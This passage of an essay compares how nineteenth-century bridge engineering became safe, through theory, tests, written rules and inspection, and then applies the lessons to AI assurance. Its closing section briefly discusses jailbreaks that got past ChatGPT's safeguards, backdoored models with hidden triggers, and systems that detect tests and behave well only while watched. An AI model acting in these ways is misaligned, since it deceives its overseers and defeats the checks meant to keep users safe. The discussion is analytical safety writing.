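As Benjamin Baker complained in 1885, the 5-ton rule treated a bridge with twenty trains a day like one with twenty an hour. It also treated the steady pull of a bridge's own weight like a pull that came and went with every train. American engineers had already begun to make such distinctions. Cooper's rules of 1884 raised the stress limit for the chords of spans over 150 feet by

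150 × (dead-load stress ÷ total stress) − 50 per cent

If half the stress was permanent, the limit rose by 25 per cent. In 1890 Cooper went further and set separate limits for dead and live load on bridges of every length. He divided the force from each load by its limit, then added the two resulting areas. For the 80-ton riveted-plate chord, this gives 23.9 square inches if the whole force comes from trains and 17.9 if half is permanent.

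For a part that was alternately pulled and pushed, Cooper increased each force by eight tenths of the smaller one before sizing the part. The table compares his rules with others for wrought iron in tension, in pounds per square inch.

| Rule | Stress comes and goes completely | Half the stress is permanent | All the stress is permanent | Equal pull and push by turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board of Trade | 11,200 | 11,200 | 11,200 | 11,200 |
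| Launhardt–Weyrauch, factor of three | 9,900 | 12,300 | 14,800 | 4,900 |
| Bouscaren, 1887 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Cooper, 1890, plates and shapes | 7,500 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 4,200 |

Fairbairn's riveted girder provides a rough check on the first column. It withstood a stress of about 10,300 pounds and broke at 14,000. The Board's limit lies between those two figures, and Cooper's is well below both. Part of Cooper's extra margin had to cover the effect of speed, which Bouscaren added to the load instead.

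Not everyone worried about repeated loading. Vose wrote in 1887 that good iron with a proper margin did not deteriorate under repeated strain, and cited the Niagara bridge after 25 years and the Menai suspension bridge after 60. These were poor examples because both were long suspension bridges. Their cables or chains carried a large permanent load, so the stress varied much less than in a short railway girder.

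None of the later formulas includes the number of trains. They assume that the load will return indefinitely and set the limit according to how much the stress changes each time. This addressed Baker's warning about busy lines, but it meant that bridges on quiet lines contained some unnecessary iron. The extra iron was probably justified, because a designer could not know how many trains a branch line would carry in thirty years.

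## Approval, inspection and liability

A specification makes a bridge safer only if somebody checks that the builder followed it. Before construction, an engineer can review the drawings and calculations and reject a bad design. During construction, an inspector can test the iron and watch the work. Once the bridge is open, an examiner can look for rust, rot, cracks and loose parts. After a collapse, a court can make the owner or the builder pay, which may persuade others to be more careful.

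These checks find different faults. Drawings show whether a rod that holds up the floor is too thin, but finding brittle iron requires breaking a sample, and finding rust requires examining the bridge itself. Nineteenth-century writers often called all of this "inspection", so a claim that inspection would have prevented a collapse could refer to any of these checks.

### British inspectors

The British system began with an Act of 1840 that created the Railway Inspectorate under the Board of Trade, according to Dujack in *The Fall of Cast Iron and the Rise of Industrial Regulation*. A company had to give notice before it opened a line, and an inspector, usually an army engineer, examined the track and bridges. From 1842 the Board could postpone the opening if he thought it dangerous, but he had no regular part in designing the bridges and did not routinely come back once trains were running.

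The inspector disliked trussed girders but passed the Dee Bridge. He had little basis for refusing, since similar bridges were standing and the Board had no stress limit for cast iron. He would have had to tell the country's best-known railway engineer that a finished bridge was unsafe, without a calculation to prove it. The company added the broken stone to the floor months after his inspection and did not have to ask him about it. The prospect of punishment was also a weak check. Dujack reports that the inquest considered a charge of manslaughter against Stephenson, but the jury did not support it.

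The Tay Bridge passed its inspection too, in 1878. The inspector wrote that he would like to see a train cross in a high wind, but the bridge opened without that test. The bracing of its piers depended on wedges that were held in place by friction and worked loose. Painters saw the bridge move sideways up to four inches as trains passed, and some passengers complained of the swaying. An examiner who understood the bracing could probably have found the trouble in time to prevent the collapse.

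The president of the court of inquiry, a lawyer, blamed Bouch. The other two members, both engineers, thought the court had no authority to assign blame. One of them was the chief inspector of railways, so he was judging a bridge his own department had passed.

British railways were also slow to pass on what their maintenance staff learned. Thorpe (1906), in *The Anatomy of Bridgework*, complained that the railways kept design and maintenance entirely separate and that new bridges still repeated faults that should have disappeared long before. He thought small bridges gave the most trouble, partly because less experienced men designed them.

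### American railroads and state commissions

The United States had no national inspectorate. Crafts writes in *Ten Years' Working of the Massachusetts Railroad Commission* that the early state commissioners dealt mainly with the location and construction of railroads and had no authority over their operation. New York created a board in 1855, abolished it two years later and revived it only in 1882, according to SNAC's *New York (State). Board of Railroad Commissioners*.

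Most railroads inspected their own bridges. They had good reason to do it well, since the Ashtabula collapse cost the Lake Shore company over half a million dollars in damages, about seven times the price of the bridge. Vose reckoned that this money would have employed six engineers permanently at $5,000 a year, which assumes a 6 per cent return. Yet more than two hundred railroad bridges fell in ten years. The superintendent of one large railroad told a legislative committee that many smaller lines were unsafe because they could not afford repairs.

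Even a solvent railroad might not have gained much by paying for better inspection. At the middle rate estimated earlier, a truss span had a 1 in 1,430 chance of falling in any year. If every collapse had cost half a million dollars, the expected damages would have been $350 a year for each span. But many collapses killed nobody. If only one in ten was as expensive as Ashtabula and the others cost little, the expected damages would have been about $35. An engineer paid $3,000 a year to look after a hundred spans would have cost $30 for each, and he would not have caught every defect.

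State inspection was often worse. One state's report described all the bridges on a line as "in excellent order", although several large wooden ones had a factor of safety of two at most, even assuming their iron was good. Another state praised an iron bridge with a factor of two and a half. In a third, the commissioners said in 1874 that a bridge should come down and repeated the warning in each of the next three years. By 1877, temporary trestles that ice or a flood could carry away were holding up much of the truss. When somebody protested publicly in 1878 that the lower chords were rotten and pulled apart, the commissioners ran an engine over the bridge and pronounced it "safe for the present".

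Vose chose these examples to support a campaign, and he does not name the states. He also says that state inspection had failed to prevent a hundred collapses in ten years. If he meant collapses in the 25 states with commissions, about two thirds of the states had only half the failures. That would slightly favour inspection, but he does not say how many bridges either group of states had.

Some railroads restricted the traffic on their bridges instead of strengthening them. After the Tariffville collapse, a New England superintendent forbade two coupled engines to cross any iron bridge. Vose showed that this barely reduced the load. By his figures, a 200-foot span carrying two engines and a train of loaded cars weighs about 337 tons in total, including the bridge (he prints 320). Replacing one 60-ton engine with 33 tons of cars removes only 27 tons, or about a twelfth of the total. A bridge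 that could not safely carry those 27 tons as well was not fit for any train.

### How towns bought bridges

Highway bridges had even less protection, because neither their owners nor the states even pretended to inspect them. When a town voted money for a bridge, agents arrived with testimonials from other towns and offered to build any type at almost any price. Officials who had never thought about bridges before taking office compared the prices and picked an offer. The careful way to buy a bridge was to hire an engineer to write the specification, check the builders' plans and watch the work, but Vose called this "very uncommon".

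Sellers could reassure doubtful buyers with a load test. One company put 58,000 pounds on a 122-foot span, less than a quarter of the load it had guaranteed, and the county commissioners said they were satisfied. The bridge that fell at Groveland had almost certainly passed the same test. A town might keep a bridge open even after a proper expert report. Experts found that the main-street bridge mentioned earlier had a factor of safety of 1.15, but the town left it open for more than a year, until public anger forced a special town meeting.

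An iron highway bridge at Dixon, Illinois, fell in May 1873 while a crowd stood on it to watch a baptism in the river. Vose put the number of dead at sixty, but the usual count is 46. He was sure that any competent engineer would have condemned the bridge after the briefest inspection, but he gave no figures for its strength.

The engineer would also have had to consider where people stand. Spectators gather along one railing, so the truss on that side carries most of their weight. Suppose a roadway is 18 feet wide and people pack a five-foot strip at one edge as tightly as Stoney's volunteers, at 150 pounds per square foot. The nearer truss then carries about 650 pounds per foot, slightly more than if the entire deck were loaded to 70 pounds per square foot.

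### Ohio's bill and the engineers' committee

After the Ashtabula bridge collapsed, the investigating committee of the Ohio legislature drafted a bill that covered every stage except liability. It set the loads and maximum stresses, and required an inspector to examine the plans of every bridge before construction and the bridge itself during and after it. The inspector would have to pass a test given by members of the American Society of Civil Engineers before the governor appointed him for five years, at no more than $3,000 a year. The bill never became law, though the state paid for some examinations for a short time.

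Vose thought that a proper system of bridge inspection would need a sizable staff, particularly at first, because nobody had ever properly examined most of the country's bridges.

The committee the civil engineers appointed in 1875 split into three pairs over enforcement. James Eads and C. Shaler Smith wanted an expert in each state, approved by the Society, to review all plans, inspect all work and investigate every accident.

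Thomas Clarke and Julius Adams expected politicians to fill inspectors' posts with their friends. They argued that a bad inspector might be worse than none, because his approval would help the owner of a weak bridge escape legal responsibility. They wanted the Society's standard of strength to become the legal one, so that a weaker bridge would count as evidence of the owner's neglect. Before any bridge opened, its designers and makers would deposit sworn plans with the Society, showing the dimensions, loads and stresses. The main pieces of iron would carry the maker's name, the place and the date.

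Alfred Boller and Charles Macdonald hoped to keep the correct standard before the public until voters demanded the necessary laws.

Clarke and Adams were right to worry about appointments, as the bridge that was "safe for the present" illustrates. They may have been too pessimistic about responsibility, since the Board of Trade's approval did not protect Bouch from blame. Their proposal was weak because a court acts only after a collapse, when the builder may have gone out of business. The deposited plans were probably the most useful part of the proposal, because another engineer could have checked them while the bridge was still standing.

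Public opinion was a poor safeguard. Vose describes an attempt to interest a leading newspaper in an unsafe New England bridge. The editor declined because he thought his readers would not care. Less than a month later, he gave three columns to a bridge disaster in Scotland and asked why nobody could tell in advance whether a bridge was safe.

### The Bussey Bridge, 1887

On the morning of 14 March 1887, a nine-car train from Dedham was crossing the Bussey Bridge, in the Boston district of West Roxbury, when the floor gave way. Twenty-three people died and more than a hundred were injured. According to the Massachusetts Board of Railroad Commissioners' *Special Report in Relation to the Disaster on Monday, March 14, 1887*, no qualified person had checked the bridge for the railroad at any stage.

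In 1876 the railroad had bought a new iron truss for one side of the bridge from Edmund Hewins, who signed his proposal on behalf of the Metropolitan Bridge Company, which did not exist. The railroad hired nobody to review the design and kept no copy of the drawings. Its superintendent of construction, George Folsom, was a machinist with no experience of building iron bridges, and he trusted Hewins to do the work properly.

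At one end of the new truss, two short iron hangers held up a floor-beam. The truss carried about four fifths of each train, because the railroad had laid a single track along one side of a bridge meant for two. The hangers were also badly shaped, so that the pull did not run down the middle of the bar. If a pull P acts at a distance e from the centre of a square bar of width b, then

highest stress = (P/b²) × (1 + 6e/b)

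An offset of a sixth of the width doubles the stress on one side. The Massachusetts Board of Railroad Commissioners found that every engine strained parts of the hangers to near or beyond their elastic limit, even without allowing for jolts. One hanger had broken across its shank, and about seven eighths of the break was old.

Folsom examined the bridge every spring and autumn. But the hangers sat inside a cast-iron block that hid all but a small part of them, and he did not know how they were made. He told the commissioners that he had never thought them important until he saw them lying on the ground.

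The commissioners had been uneasy about the bridge. In 1881 they called it "an oddity among bridges" and suggested loading it at intervals and recording how far it sagged. The railroad made one test and sent them no record. The commissioners believed a series of tests would have settled whether the bridge was keeping its strength. This is doubtful, because Fairbairn's riveted girder had given no such warning.

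The commissioners had also told the railroad to lay the ties on its bridges closer together and to fit guard rails, but it changed nothing. Folsom had a "feeling" that guard rails might do more harm than good, and the railroad's superintendent agreed. After the collapse, engineers measured gaps of 15 to 18 inches between the ties, where Folsom had reported eight. Gaps that wide would have let a derailed train wreck the bridge, though they did not cause this disaster.

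According to Griggs, in *Bussey Bridge Disaster, aka Forest Hills Bridge, 1887*, the Bussey Bridge was a 120-foot span that crossed the street at 45 degrees, and its odd angle and high embankments had frightened passengers for years. They were right that the bridge was dangerous, but they could not have told anyone what to repair.

### What Massachusetts and New York did next

The Massachusetts Board of Railroad Commissioners admitted that its examinations were "cursory", since the state had more than a thousand bridges and the commissioners had other duties. It asked for a law requiring every railroad to have its bridges examined by an experienced civil engineer at least every two years. The engineer would report to both the state and the railroad, with drawings and calculated stresses if the board wanted them, and the board would employ an expert to check the reports. Massachusetts General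 Court's *Section 83* still requires an examination by a competent engineer every two years.

The board's first expert was George Swain, a professor who had impressed it with his evidence on the Bussey collapse. He held the post for 27 years and examined more than 2,000 bridges. Hovgaard (1936), in *Biographical Memoir of George Fillmore Swain*, writes that Swain steadily brought the bridges into good condition and that no accident followed for which he could be held responsible. If a thousand bridges had continued to collapse at 0.21 to 0.7 per cent per decade, the range estimated earlier for everything from trestles to trusses, about 6 to 19 would have fallen in that time. Swain's record is encouraging but weak evidence, because it comes from a memorial tribute and does not rule out collapses for which he was not held responsible. Hovgaard also does not say how many bridges the railroads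 repaired or replaced.

New York had started earlier, in 1884, when its commissioners hired a bridge engineer, Charles Stowell, to examine the plans and stresses of every railroad bridge in the state. Their 1891 report listed each bar's size, the force in it and any strengthening it needed. According to "Charles F. Stowell" in *Landmarks of Albany County, New York* (1897), the railroads then strengthened or rebuilt "probably one-half" of the bridges, and none had broken down since.

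The first claim is the best available measure of what inspection changed, though it is a biographer's estimate. Some of the work would have happened anyway, because engines and cars had doubled in weight within twenty years. One bridge in the report, a wooden truss of 1882, shows how a bridge could be strengthened. According to the Allegany County Historical Society, it originally spanned nearly 102 feet, but by 1891 extra supports had shortened the span to 61 feet. Under an evenly spread load, the shorter span reduces the greatest bending moment by 64 per cent. The Society's entry does not record who ordered the change or why.

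The claim that no bridge had fallen was soon out of date, if it was ever true. The truss at Fish's Eddy collapsed that same year, possibly because of its hangers, and a table of forces in the main bars would not necessarily show that a hanger was bad. There were also too few failures to prove much. If the three that prompted the 1891 report had all come within six years and the risk had stayed the same, the chance of at most one failure in the next six years would still have been one in five.

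### Would inspection have prevented nearly all collapses?

Vose made this claim even though he admitted that ordinary inspection would have missed the bad iron at Tariffville. He doubted that the best inspection in the country would have condemned that bridge. The table compares his claim with seven collapses.

| Collapse | Suspected weakness | What could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| Dee Bridge, 1847 | Castings too weak without help from the rods | Calculation, with a stress limit for cast iron |
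| Ashtabula, 1876 | Slender diagonals; an air hole in a casting | Calculation for the diagonals; probably nothing for the hole |
| Tariffville, 1878 | Poor iron, or rods thinned by screw threads | Breaking a sample; checking the size of the rods |
| Tay Bridge, 1879 | Weak bracing that worked loose | Calculation for wind; examination in service |
| Groveland, 1881 | Too little iron for the promised load | Calculation |
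| Bussey Bridge, 1887 | Off-centre hangers, hidden from view | Review of the drawings |
| Norwood Junction, 1891 | A flaw inside a casting | Probably nothing then available |

Of these bridges, probably only the Tay Bridge showed visible signs of danger. To find the danger in most of the others, an engineer needed drawings, measurements or a piece of the iron. Vose wanted inspectors to have all of these, along with a history of each bridge, so his claim is reasonable for the whole system he proposed but wrong for ordinary inspection. It is stronger for dangerous floors, which anyone could find with a ruler.

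Vose's system would have worked better for new bridges than for old ones. Hundreds of wooden bridges in New England had iron rods like Tariffville's, and nobody knew where the iron had come from. An engineer could have replaced one rod on each bridge and broken the old one in a testing machine, but a good result would not have guaranteed that the other rods were sound. Vose preferred to treat an old wooden bridge as unsafe until someone proved otherwise, and admitted this was unpopular.

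A strict inspector would also have condemned some bridges that were in no immediate danger. Thorpe examined the cast-iron columns under some street bridges and found cracks in about one in four, yet the bridges were still standing. On another bridge, the outer girders bent sideways under every train. He estimated that the bending put a stress of 10 tons per square inch on one edge of the iron, twice the Board of Trade's limit. About three hundred trains a day had crossed in each direction for many years, yet the girders sprang back straight when workmen took them down.

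## Which cause did most

The case for theory runs roughly as follows:

1. A bridge falls when the force in some part exceeds what that part can bear.
2. Only structural theory lets an engineer find that force before building the bridge.
3. Engineers used theory more and more as the nineteenth century went on.
4. Over the same period, bridges fell less often.
5. Therefore theory made bridges safe.

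The rival case gives the credit to collapses:

1. Every design rests on assumptions, and some of them are wrong without anyone knowing it.
2. A calculation can't expose a wrong assumption that is built into it, but a collapse can.
3. After collapses, engineers changed how they built.
4. Bridges then fell less often.
5. Therefore accumulated failures made bridges safe.

Both arguments depend on bridges having become safer, but the surviving counts support that only weakly. Neither argument rules out that other changes of the period, such as better metal, caused any improvement.

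The case for theory also leaves out damage from rot, floods and derailed trains. If we credit only failures, we leave out what engineers learned from deliberate tests. Fairbairn's tests on model tubes showed, without hurting anyone, that some assumptions about thin plates were wrong.

Engineers did not always change how they built after a collapse. Jordan (1913), in *Die künstlerische Gestaltung von Eisenkonstruktionen*, lists bridges whose top chords buckled sideways for lack of bracing at Lugos in Hungary in 1841, at Günzburg in Bavaria in 1854 and at Rykon-Zell in Switzerland in 1883. An Austrian road bridge buckled for the same reason during construction in 1891. Bridge Owners' Forum's *Bergbrücke, truss bridge* gives the cause as "limited knowledge", although the failure at Lugos had shown the danger fifty years earlier.

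### Timing

If a change made bridges safer, failures should drop soon after builders adopted it. Suppose a change cut the failure rate by a quarter on a network that had been losing twenty bridges a year. Failures over five years would fall from about 100 to 75, and chance alone would produce a drop that large about one time in thirty. An analyst would need at least five years of good records on each side of the change. But between 1871 and 1879 American engineers printed their first general specifications, the Ashtabula bridge fell, the railroad that owned it tightened its rules, and the government installed a machine that could break full-size columns. Even a perfect count of failures could not separate the effects of changes that came so close together.

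Long delays are more informative. Whipple's method had been in print for about 25 years or more before the decade in which Vose counted two hundred railroad bridge failures. Many American bridges still lacked safe floors thirty years after the Des Jardines Canal disaster. So neither publishing a theory nor knowing the lesson of a collapse was enough to make bridges safe.

Changes came fastest when a government stepped in. Britain asked its railways to prop up doubtful cast-iron girders within a month of the Dee collapse. Switzerland set national rules for bridge calculations fourteen months after the Münchenstein disaster. In the United States, each bridge's owner usually decided what to do, and many did nothing. These are very few cases, but they suggest that enforcement greatly affected how fast lessons spread.

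### Comparing countries

Britain had government inspectors from 1840, but its ordinary engineering offices used little theory. Smith quotes the engineer William Anderson, who warned in 1892 that Britain was "not keeping pace with its neighbours" in applying abstract science.

Yet Britain's iron railway bridges may have been safer than American trusses. Matheson knew of fewer than three failures by 1874. The lowest estimate for American truss spans is that 0.5 per cent fell per decade. At that rate, three failures in 25 years would mean Britain had only about 240 iron railway bridges, and it must have had many more. If Matheson had heard of only one failure in ten, the number would be about 2,400. Britain probably had more than that too, but this is less certain.

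The comparison is also unfair to the Americans, whose trusses were mostly wooden until the 1880s and often longer than British girders. British inspectors don't deserve much of the credit, since they passed both the Dee and the Tay bridges. Heavy girders, copied from ones that had lasted, probably did more to make British bridges safe.

German engineers had more theory, and several German states ran their own railways. According to Mehrtens (1900), in *A Hundred Years of German Bridge Building*, the Bavarian engineer Heinrich Gerber published a stress rule in 1859 that took account of the difference between dead and live load. In effect, it counted the weight of the train three times. If E is the force from the dead load and P the force from the live load, the working stress in tons per square inch is

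f = 10.16 × (E + P) / (E + 3P)

A purely permanent load gives 10.16 tons, about the elastic limit, and a purely live load gives 3.4 tons. Equal permanent and live loads give 5.1 tons, almost exactly the flat British limit. In 1872 the Bavarian State Railways adopted a later formula that Gerber had based on Wöhler's tests. Prussia's state railways eventually chose fixed limits instead, based mainly on the span and on how directly the train loaded each part.

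German practice also depended on British experiments. Mehrtens writes that German designers at first took their stress limits from Hodgkinson and Fairbairn. Carl Lentze, who built a large railway bridge at Dirschau, planned to test a full-size trial span but dropped the idea after hearing how well the Britannia Bridge had turned out.

French designers were well trained too. Théophile Seyrig, who designed many of Gustave Eiffel's largest early structures, had studied at the École Centrale in Paris, according to Fivet, Ochsendorf and Zastavni. But even a great theorist like Navier could build a bad bridge. His suspension bridge over the Seine, built in 1824–26, never opened.

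No one seems to have counted French or German collapses against the number of bridges standing, so we cannot tell whether theory and state control gave those countries a better record than Britain's. The United States had truss theory early but weak state control, and many of its bridges fell. That fits the view that theory does little unless someone makes builders use it, though timber construction and derailments could explain much of the American record.

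### Münchenstein, 1891

On 14 June 1891 a railway bridge over the River Birs at Münchenstein, near Basel, collapsed under a crowded train with two locomotives. ITJ's *Switzerland's worst railway accident* (2021) puts the toll at 73 dead and 171 injured. Eiffel's firm had built the 42-metre wrought-iron span in the 1870s. Three years before the collapse, Eiffel had complained that English engineers almost bypassed calculation.

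Ludwig von Tetmajer, who ran the federal materials-testing laboratory in Zurich, investigated the collapse and concluded that Euler's buckling formula needed correcting. From tests on struts he fitted a straight line, which for wrought iron gives the breaking stress in tons per square inch as

p = 19.2 − 0.082 × L/r

where L is the length of a strut whose ends can turn and r is its radius of gyration, which measures how far the metal lies from the centre line. The line applies up to a ratio of about 112, and Euler's formula beyond it.

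The table shows how much this matters for a designer who uses Euler's formula with a factor of safety of five and limits compressive stress to 3.8 tons per square inch. Swiss designers used that stress limit in the 1870s.

| L/r | Breaking stress, Euler | Breaking stress, Tetmajer | Stress the designer allows | Real factor of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 34.8 | 14.3 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| 80 | 19.6 | 12.7 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
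| 100 | 12.5 | 11.0 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| 120 | 8.7 | 8.7 | 1.7 | 5.0 |

Using Euler's formula could therefore reduce a safety factor of five to a little over three. That error is serious but too small to bring down a bridge by itself. It was also avoidable, because Hodgkinson's tests, published in 1840, had shown the same problem, and British and American designers had used Gordon's formula for decades.

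Other weaknesses must have contributed. Bridge Owners' Forum's *Truss bridge near Mönchenstein (Basle)* describes the bridge as too weak, with off-centre diagonals. A flood in 1881 had undermined one end of the bridge, and the iron cracked before the railway repaired it. According to Die Grenzboten's *Eiserne Brücken* (1895), the official commission blamed bad metal and faulty design, but other experts rejected both explanations and blamed heavier locomotives or a derailment. The magazine is not a strong source on engineering, since it gave more than double the actual death toll for the Tay disaster, but it is good evidence that the experts disagreed.

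The bridge was also very light. The Swiss Federal Department of Posts and Railways admitted in its *Rapport sur les épreuves de charge jusqu'à rupture de l'ancien pont* (1895) that engineers of the previous thirty years had often tried to save weight with new types of bridge whose details were sometimes faulty. A 25-metre bridge of 1856 weighed 1.73 tonnes per metre, while the 42-metre one at Münchenstein weighed only 1.2. For bridges of the same shape, load and stress, the weight per metre rises roughly in proportion to the span, so a 42-metre bridge with the 1856 proportions would have weighed about 2.9 tonnes per metre. Some of the saving came from a more efficient shape, but some probably came from a smaller safety margin.

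Jordan saw the same problem in other collapses of the time. Almost all involved new, long, lightly loaded spans with bars that were strong enough for a direct push or pull but not stiff enough to resist buckling. A designer who checks only the stress in a lightly loaded strut will make it too thin. Designers had been making this mistake without knowing it, and extra iron had protected them until better calculation allowed them to remove it.

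In April 1894 the Swiss tested an old railway bridge at Wolhusen until it broke. Workers stacked rails on the 48-metre truss, which had been built in 1874 and since replaced, for about two weeks. The bow in one diagonal slowly grew from 4 millimetres to 12, and then the diagonal suddenly buckled, surprising onlookers who had expected the bridge to hold much more. The department put the bridge's real factor of safety at about 2.5 for ordinary heavy trains, whereas designers aimed for four or five.

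Euler's formula predicted the failure of that diagonal well. The bar failed under 67 tonnes, the load the formula gives for a strut 0.72 times as long with freely turning ends, and Swiss engineers already made a similar allowance for riveted ends. The stress was only 6.8 tons per square inch, less than twice the 3.8 tons the designer had allowed in compression. The surviving calculations from 1874 don't show how the designer allowed for buckling, if at all. At Wolhusen the theory was right but the designer seems not to have used it, whereas Münchenstein is usually cited as an example of a wrong theory.

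Theory could also underestimate strength. Calculations that included the bending at the riveted joints had suggested the ends of the Wolhusen truss would probably break first. The ends held because the iron yielded slightly and passed load to other parts.

In August 1892 the federal government ordered every Swiss railway to calculate its bridges on the same basis. By 1895 the railways had strengthened several bridges and replaced a few, and they and the government had set up bridge inspection services. Within four years of the Münchenstein disaster, the Swiss had investigated the collapse, tested a bridge to destruction, written common rules and begun to enforce them.

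### Quebec, 1907

The cantilever bridge over the St. Lawrence at Quebec had nearly every advantage that earlier bridges lacked. Its consulting engineer, Theodore Cooper, had written the best-known American bridge specifications. Its builder, the Phoenix Bridge Company, was the successor to Clarke, Reeves, whose 1871 specifications had been among the first. The bridge was made of steel, and its designers calculated the force in every part.

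The main span was to be the longest in the world. In 1900 Cooper lengthened it from 1,600 feet to 1,800, partly to keep the piers out of deep water. Enlarging a bridge by an eighth in every dimension raises the stress from its own weight by an eighth. A designer has to guess the weight, size the bars, add up what they weigh and repeat the calculation with the new figure. The company did not properly repeat it for the longer span. The steel turned out to weigh about 73 million pounds instead of 62 million, an error of 18 per cent. By the time Cooper learned of this, much of the steel was already in place. He estimated that the stresses would rise by 7 to 10 per cent and accepted the increase.

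Cooper had already set unusually high stress limits, up to 24,000 pounds per square inch under the worst combination of loads. Ordinary bridge steel yields at about 33,000, so the safety factor against yielding was only about 1.4. When an engineer in the Canadian government objected, Cooper persuaded the government to leave the final decision to him.

In August 1907 workers noticed that some of the lower chords were bending. The bow in one of them grew from three quarters of an inch to two and a quarter inches in about a week. The company's engineers suggested that the chord had been bent before it reached the site. Cooper was in New York and had not visited the bridge for years. On 29 August his inspector brought him the measurements, and Cooper telegraphed the company's office in Pennsylvania to add no more load. Nobody stopped work at Quebec, and the bridge fell that afternoon, killing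 75 workers.

The error in the weight can't be the whole explanation, because the unfinished bridge had never carried a train. A chord of the intended strength could have carried the extra 18 per cent of dead load. The main weakness was probably the latticework joining the four ribs of each chord, which was too light to make them act as one strut. The German engineer Friedrich Engesser had published a way to allow for this effect in 1891. Testing a smaller copy of the chord could also have revealed the weakness, and the investigators ran such tests after the collapse.

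Other engineers soon applied the lesson of the Quebec collapse. Jordan reports that engineers rechecked the Blackwell's Island Bridge in New York, then under construction, and found that both its weight and its stresses were higher than its designers had calculated. The bridge opened in 1909 with only two of its four elevated-railway tracks in use. *Column Buckling Theory* cites tests of steel columns at Watertown Arsenal in 1908 and of large bridge columns by the US Bureau of Standards in 1918, although the Watertown tests may have begun before the collapse.

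### Collapse by collapse

The table gives a rough judgement of whether each safeguard, as it stood before the collapse, could have prevented that collapse. "Theory" includes formulas that engineers had fitted to tests, and "inspection" includes a review of the drawings.

| Collapse | Theory | Record of earlier failures | New tests | Written rules | Inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, 1847 | Probably | No | Probably | No | Possibly |
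| Lackawaxen (Rider truss), 1850 | Probably | No | Possibly | No | No |
| Ashtabula, 1876 | Probably | No | Possibly | Probably | Probably |
| Tariffville, 1878 | Possibly | No | Probably | Probably | No |
| Tay, 1879 | Possibly | Possibly | Probably | No | Probably |
| Bussey, 1887 | Probably | No | No | Possibly | Probably |
| Norwood Junction, 1891 | No | Probably | Possibly | No | No |
| Münchenstein, 1891 | Probably | Possibly | Probably | No | Possibly |
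| Quebec, 1907 | Possibly | No | Probably | Probably | Possibly |

Every row has at least one "probably", so preventing these collapses did not require a new discovery. Theory and tests would each probably have prevented five of the nine, but the safeguards often depended on each other. At Ashtabula, for example, an inspector would have needed Gordon's formula to see that the diagonals were too weak.

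The record of earlier failures appears to be of little use here because the list consists of famous collapses, many of which became famous for failing in a new way. The result would be very different for all two hundred of Vose's railroad failures. If derailments caused about half of them, engineers already knew from earlier wrecks how to prevent a large share.

### Did the causes work only together?

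One way to reconcile the two arguments is to say that each cause contributed something different. Engineers learned from collapses what to study, got their numbers from tests, used theory to apply the results to new spans, and spread them through specifications, while inspectors made sure that builders complied. Pomares and colleagues (2021) support part of this account when they credit the Dee, Tay, Quebec and Tacoma collapses with stimulating research on buckling. Quebec is a good example, but the other three are weaker because wind destroyed the Tacoma bridge and buckling was at most one of several suspected causes at the Dee and the Tay.

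Some of the causes could make bridges safer without the others. After a few wrecks, a competent carpenter could build a safer bridge floor without new theory or laboratory tests. The tests and calculations behind the Britannia Bridge began before the Dee bridge fell, so that failure did not prompt them. Replacing a rotting timber truss with an iron one could make a line safer even if nobody in the railroad's office could calculate the stresses in either.

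For ordinary American railroad bridges, safer floors and the switch from timber to iron probably did the most. Safe floors everywhere might have prevented up to half of the collapses, if floors were to blame for the same share of all collapses as Vose gave for the worst disasters. Replacing timber with iron could have cut the failure rate by up to 46 per cent. If both changes had their full effect independently, they would have prevented about 73 per cent of the collapses (1 − 0.5 × 0.54). The real figure must be lower because many railroads ignored the advice about floors, but better truss calculations still can't explain as much of the improvement as the case for theory requires.

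The combined explanation works better for long, light or unfamiliar bridges. At Münchenstein the missing knowledge was in British test results, and at Quebec it was partly in a German paper. In both cases somebody knew enough to suspect the struts, but nobody with the authority to change the design used that knowledge.

Records from enough railroads could prove even this narrower explanation wrong. Take calculation and inspection, and suppose that 100 bridges fall on railroads that do neither. If each practice alone cuts failures by 30 per cent and the two work separately, then 70 bridges fall with either one and 49 with both. If they work mainly as a pair, perhaps 95 fall with either one and 49 with both. An analyst could compare the failure rates, F, of otherwise similar railroads:

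R = (F with both × F with neither) / (F with calculation only × F with inspection only)

R is 1 if the practices work separately and about 0.54 in the example where they work mainly as a pair. A value near or above 1 for long iron spans would refute the combined explanation for these two causes. So would evidence that British firms with little theory built long spans that fell as rarely as Bavarian ones designed by Gerber's rules. New York is probably the best American place to start, because it began checking bridge stresses early.

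## The argument that AI assurance needs theory first

In most of the famous bridge collapses, somebody already had knowledge that could have prevented the disaster. AI developers are worse off, because nobody can calculate in advance how a large neural network will behave in every situation it meets. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that developers of dangerous systems should have to back their claims of safety with a quantitative guarantee. Their argument has six steps:

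1. Some AI systems will soon be at least as safety-critical as aircraft or nuclear plants, so they should meet standards at least as strict.
2. Tests can miss failures that are rare or hidden.
3. Conditions change after release, partly because powerful AI changes them.
4. Adversaries search for the weaknesses that testers missed.
5. Testing alone therefore can't justify high confidence.
6. High confidence requires a mathematical model of the world, a precise statement of what counts as safe, and a way to prove that the system meets it.

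The argument mentions bridges in only one sentence, as an illustration. The claim that a quarter of bridges collapsed is almost certainly wrong, so the illustration no longer shows theory producing a huge improvement, but none of the argument's six steps depends on it. The history of bridges also has little bearing on step 4, because the loads from a gale are not chosen to find a bridge's weakest bar.

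### Rare, hidden and hostile

Testers examined ChatGPT for several months before its release, but users found ways around its safeguards within a day. Random testing is a poor guide to what an attacker can do. Suppose one prompt in a billion gets past a chatbot's safeguards. A developer who tries a million random prompts has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding one. An attacker can start from prompts that nearly worked and improve them, and once somebody publishes a prompt that works, anybody can use it. After that, the failure rate depends mostly on how many people want to misuse the chatbot.

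Some failures may be hidden on purpose. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that someone could build a backdoor into a model, so that it misbehaves when it receives a secret trigger, and that cryptography can make the trigger extremely hard to find. They also worry that a system might detect a test and behave well only during it. An iron column can't change its behaviour for a test, so when Hodgkinson broke one, he learned something about every similar column in service. A system's good behaviour in a test it detects is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

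Changing conditions are a more familiar problem. Once human drivers are used to autonomous cars, they may drive more aggressively around them, and earlier tests would then overstate the cars' safety. Bridge engineers had a similar problem as trains grew heavier, but they could weigh the new locomotives and repeat the calculation.

### A million safe miles

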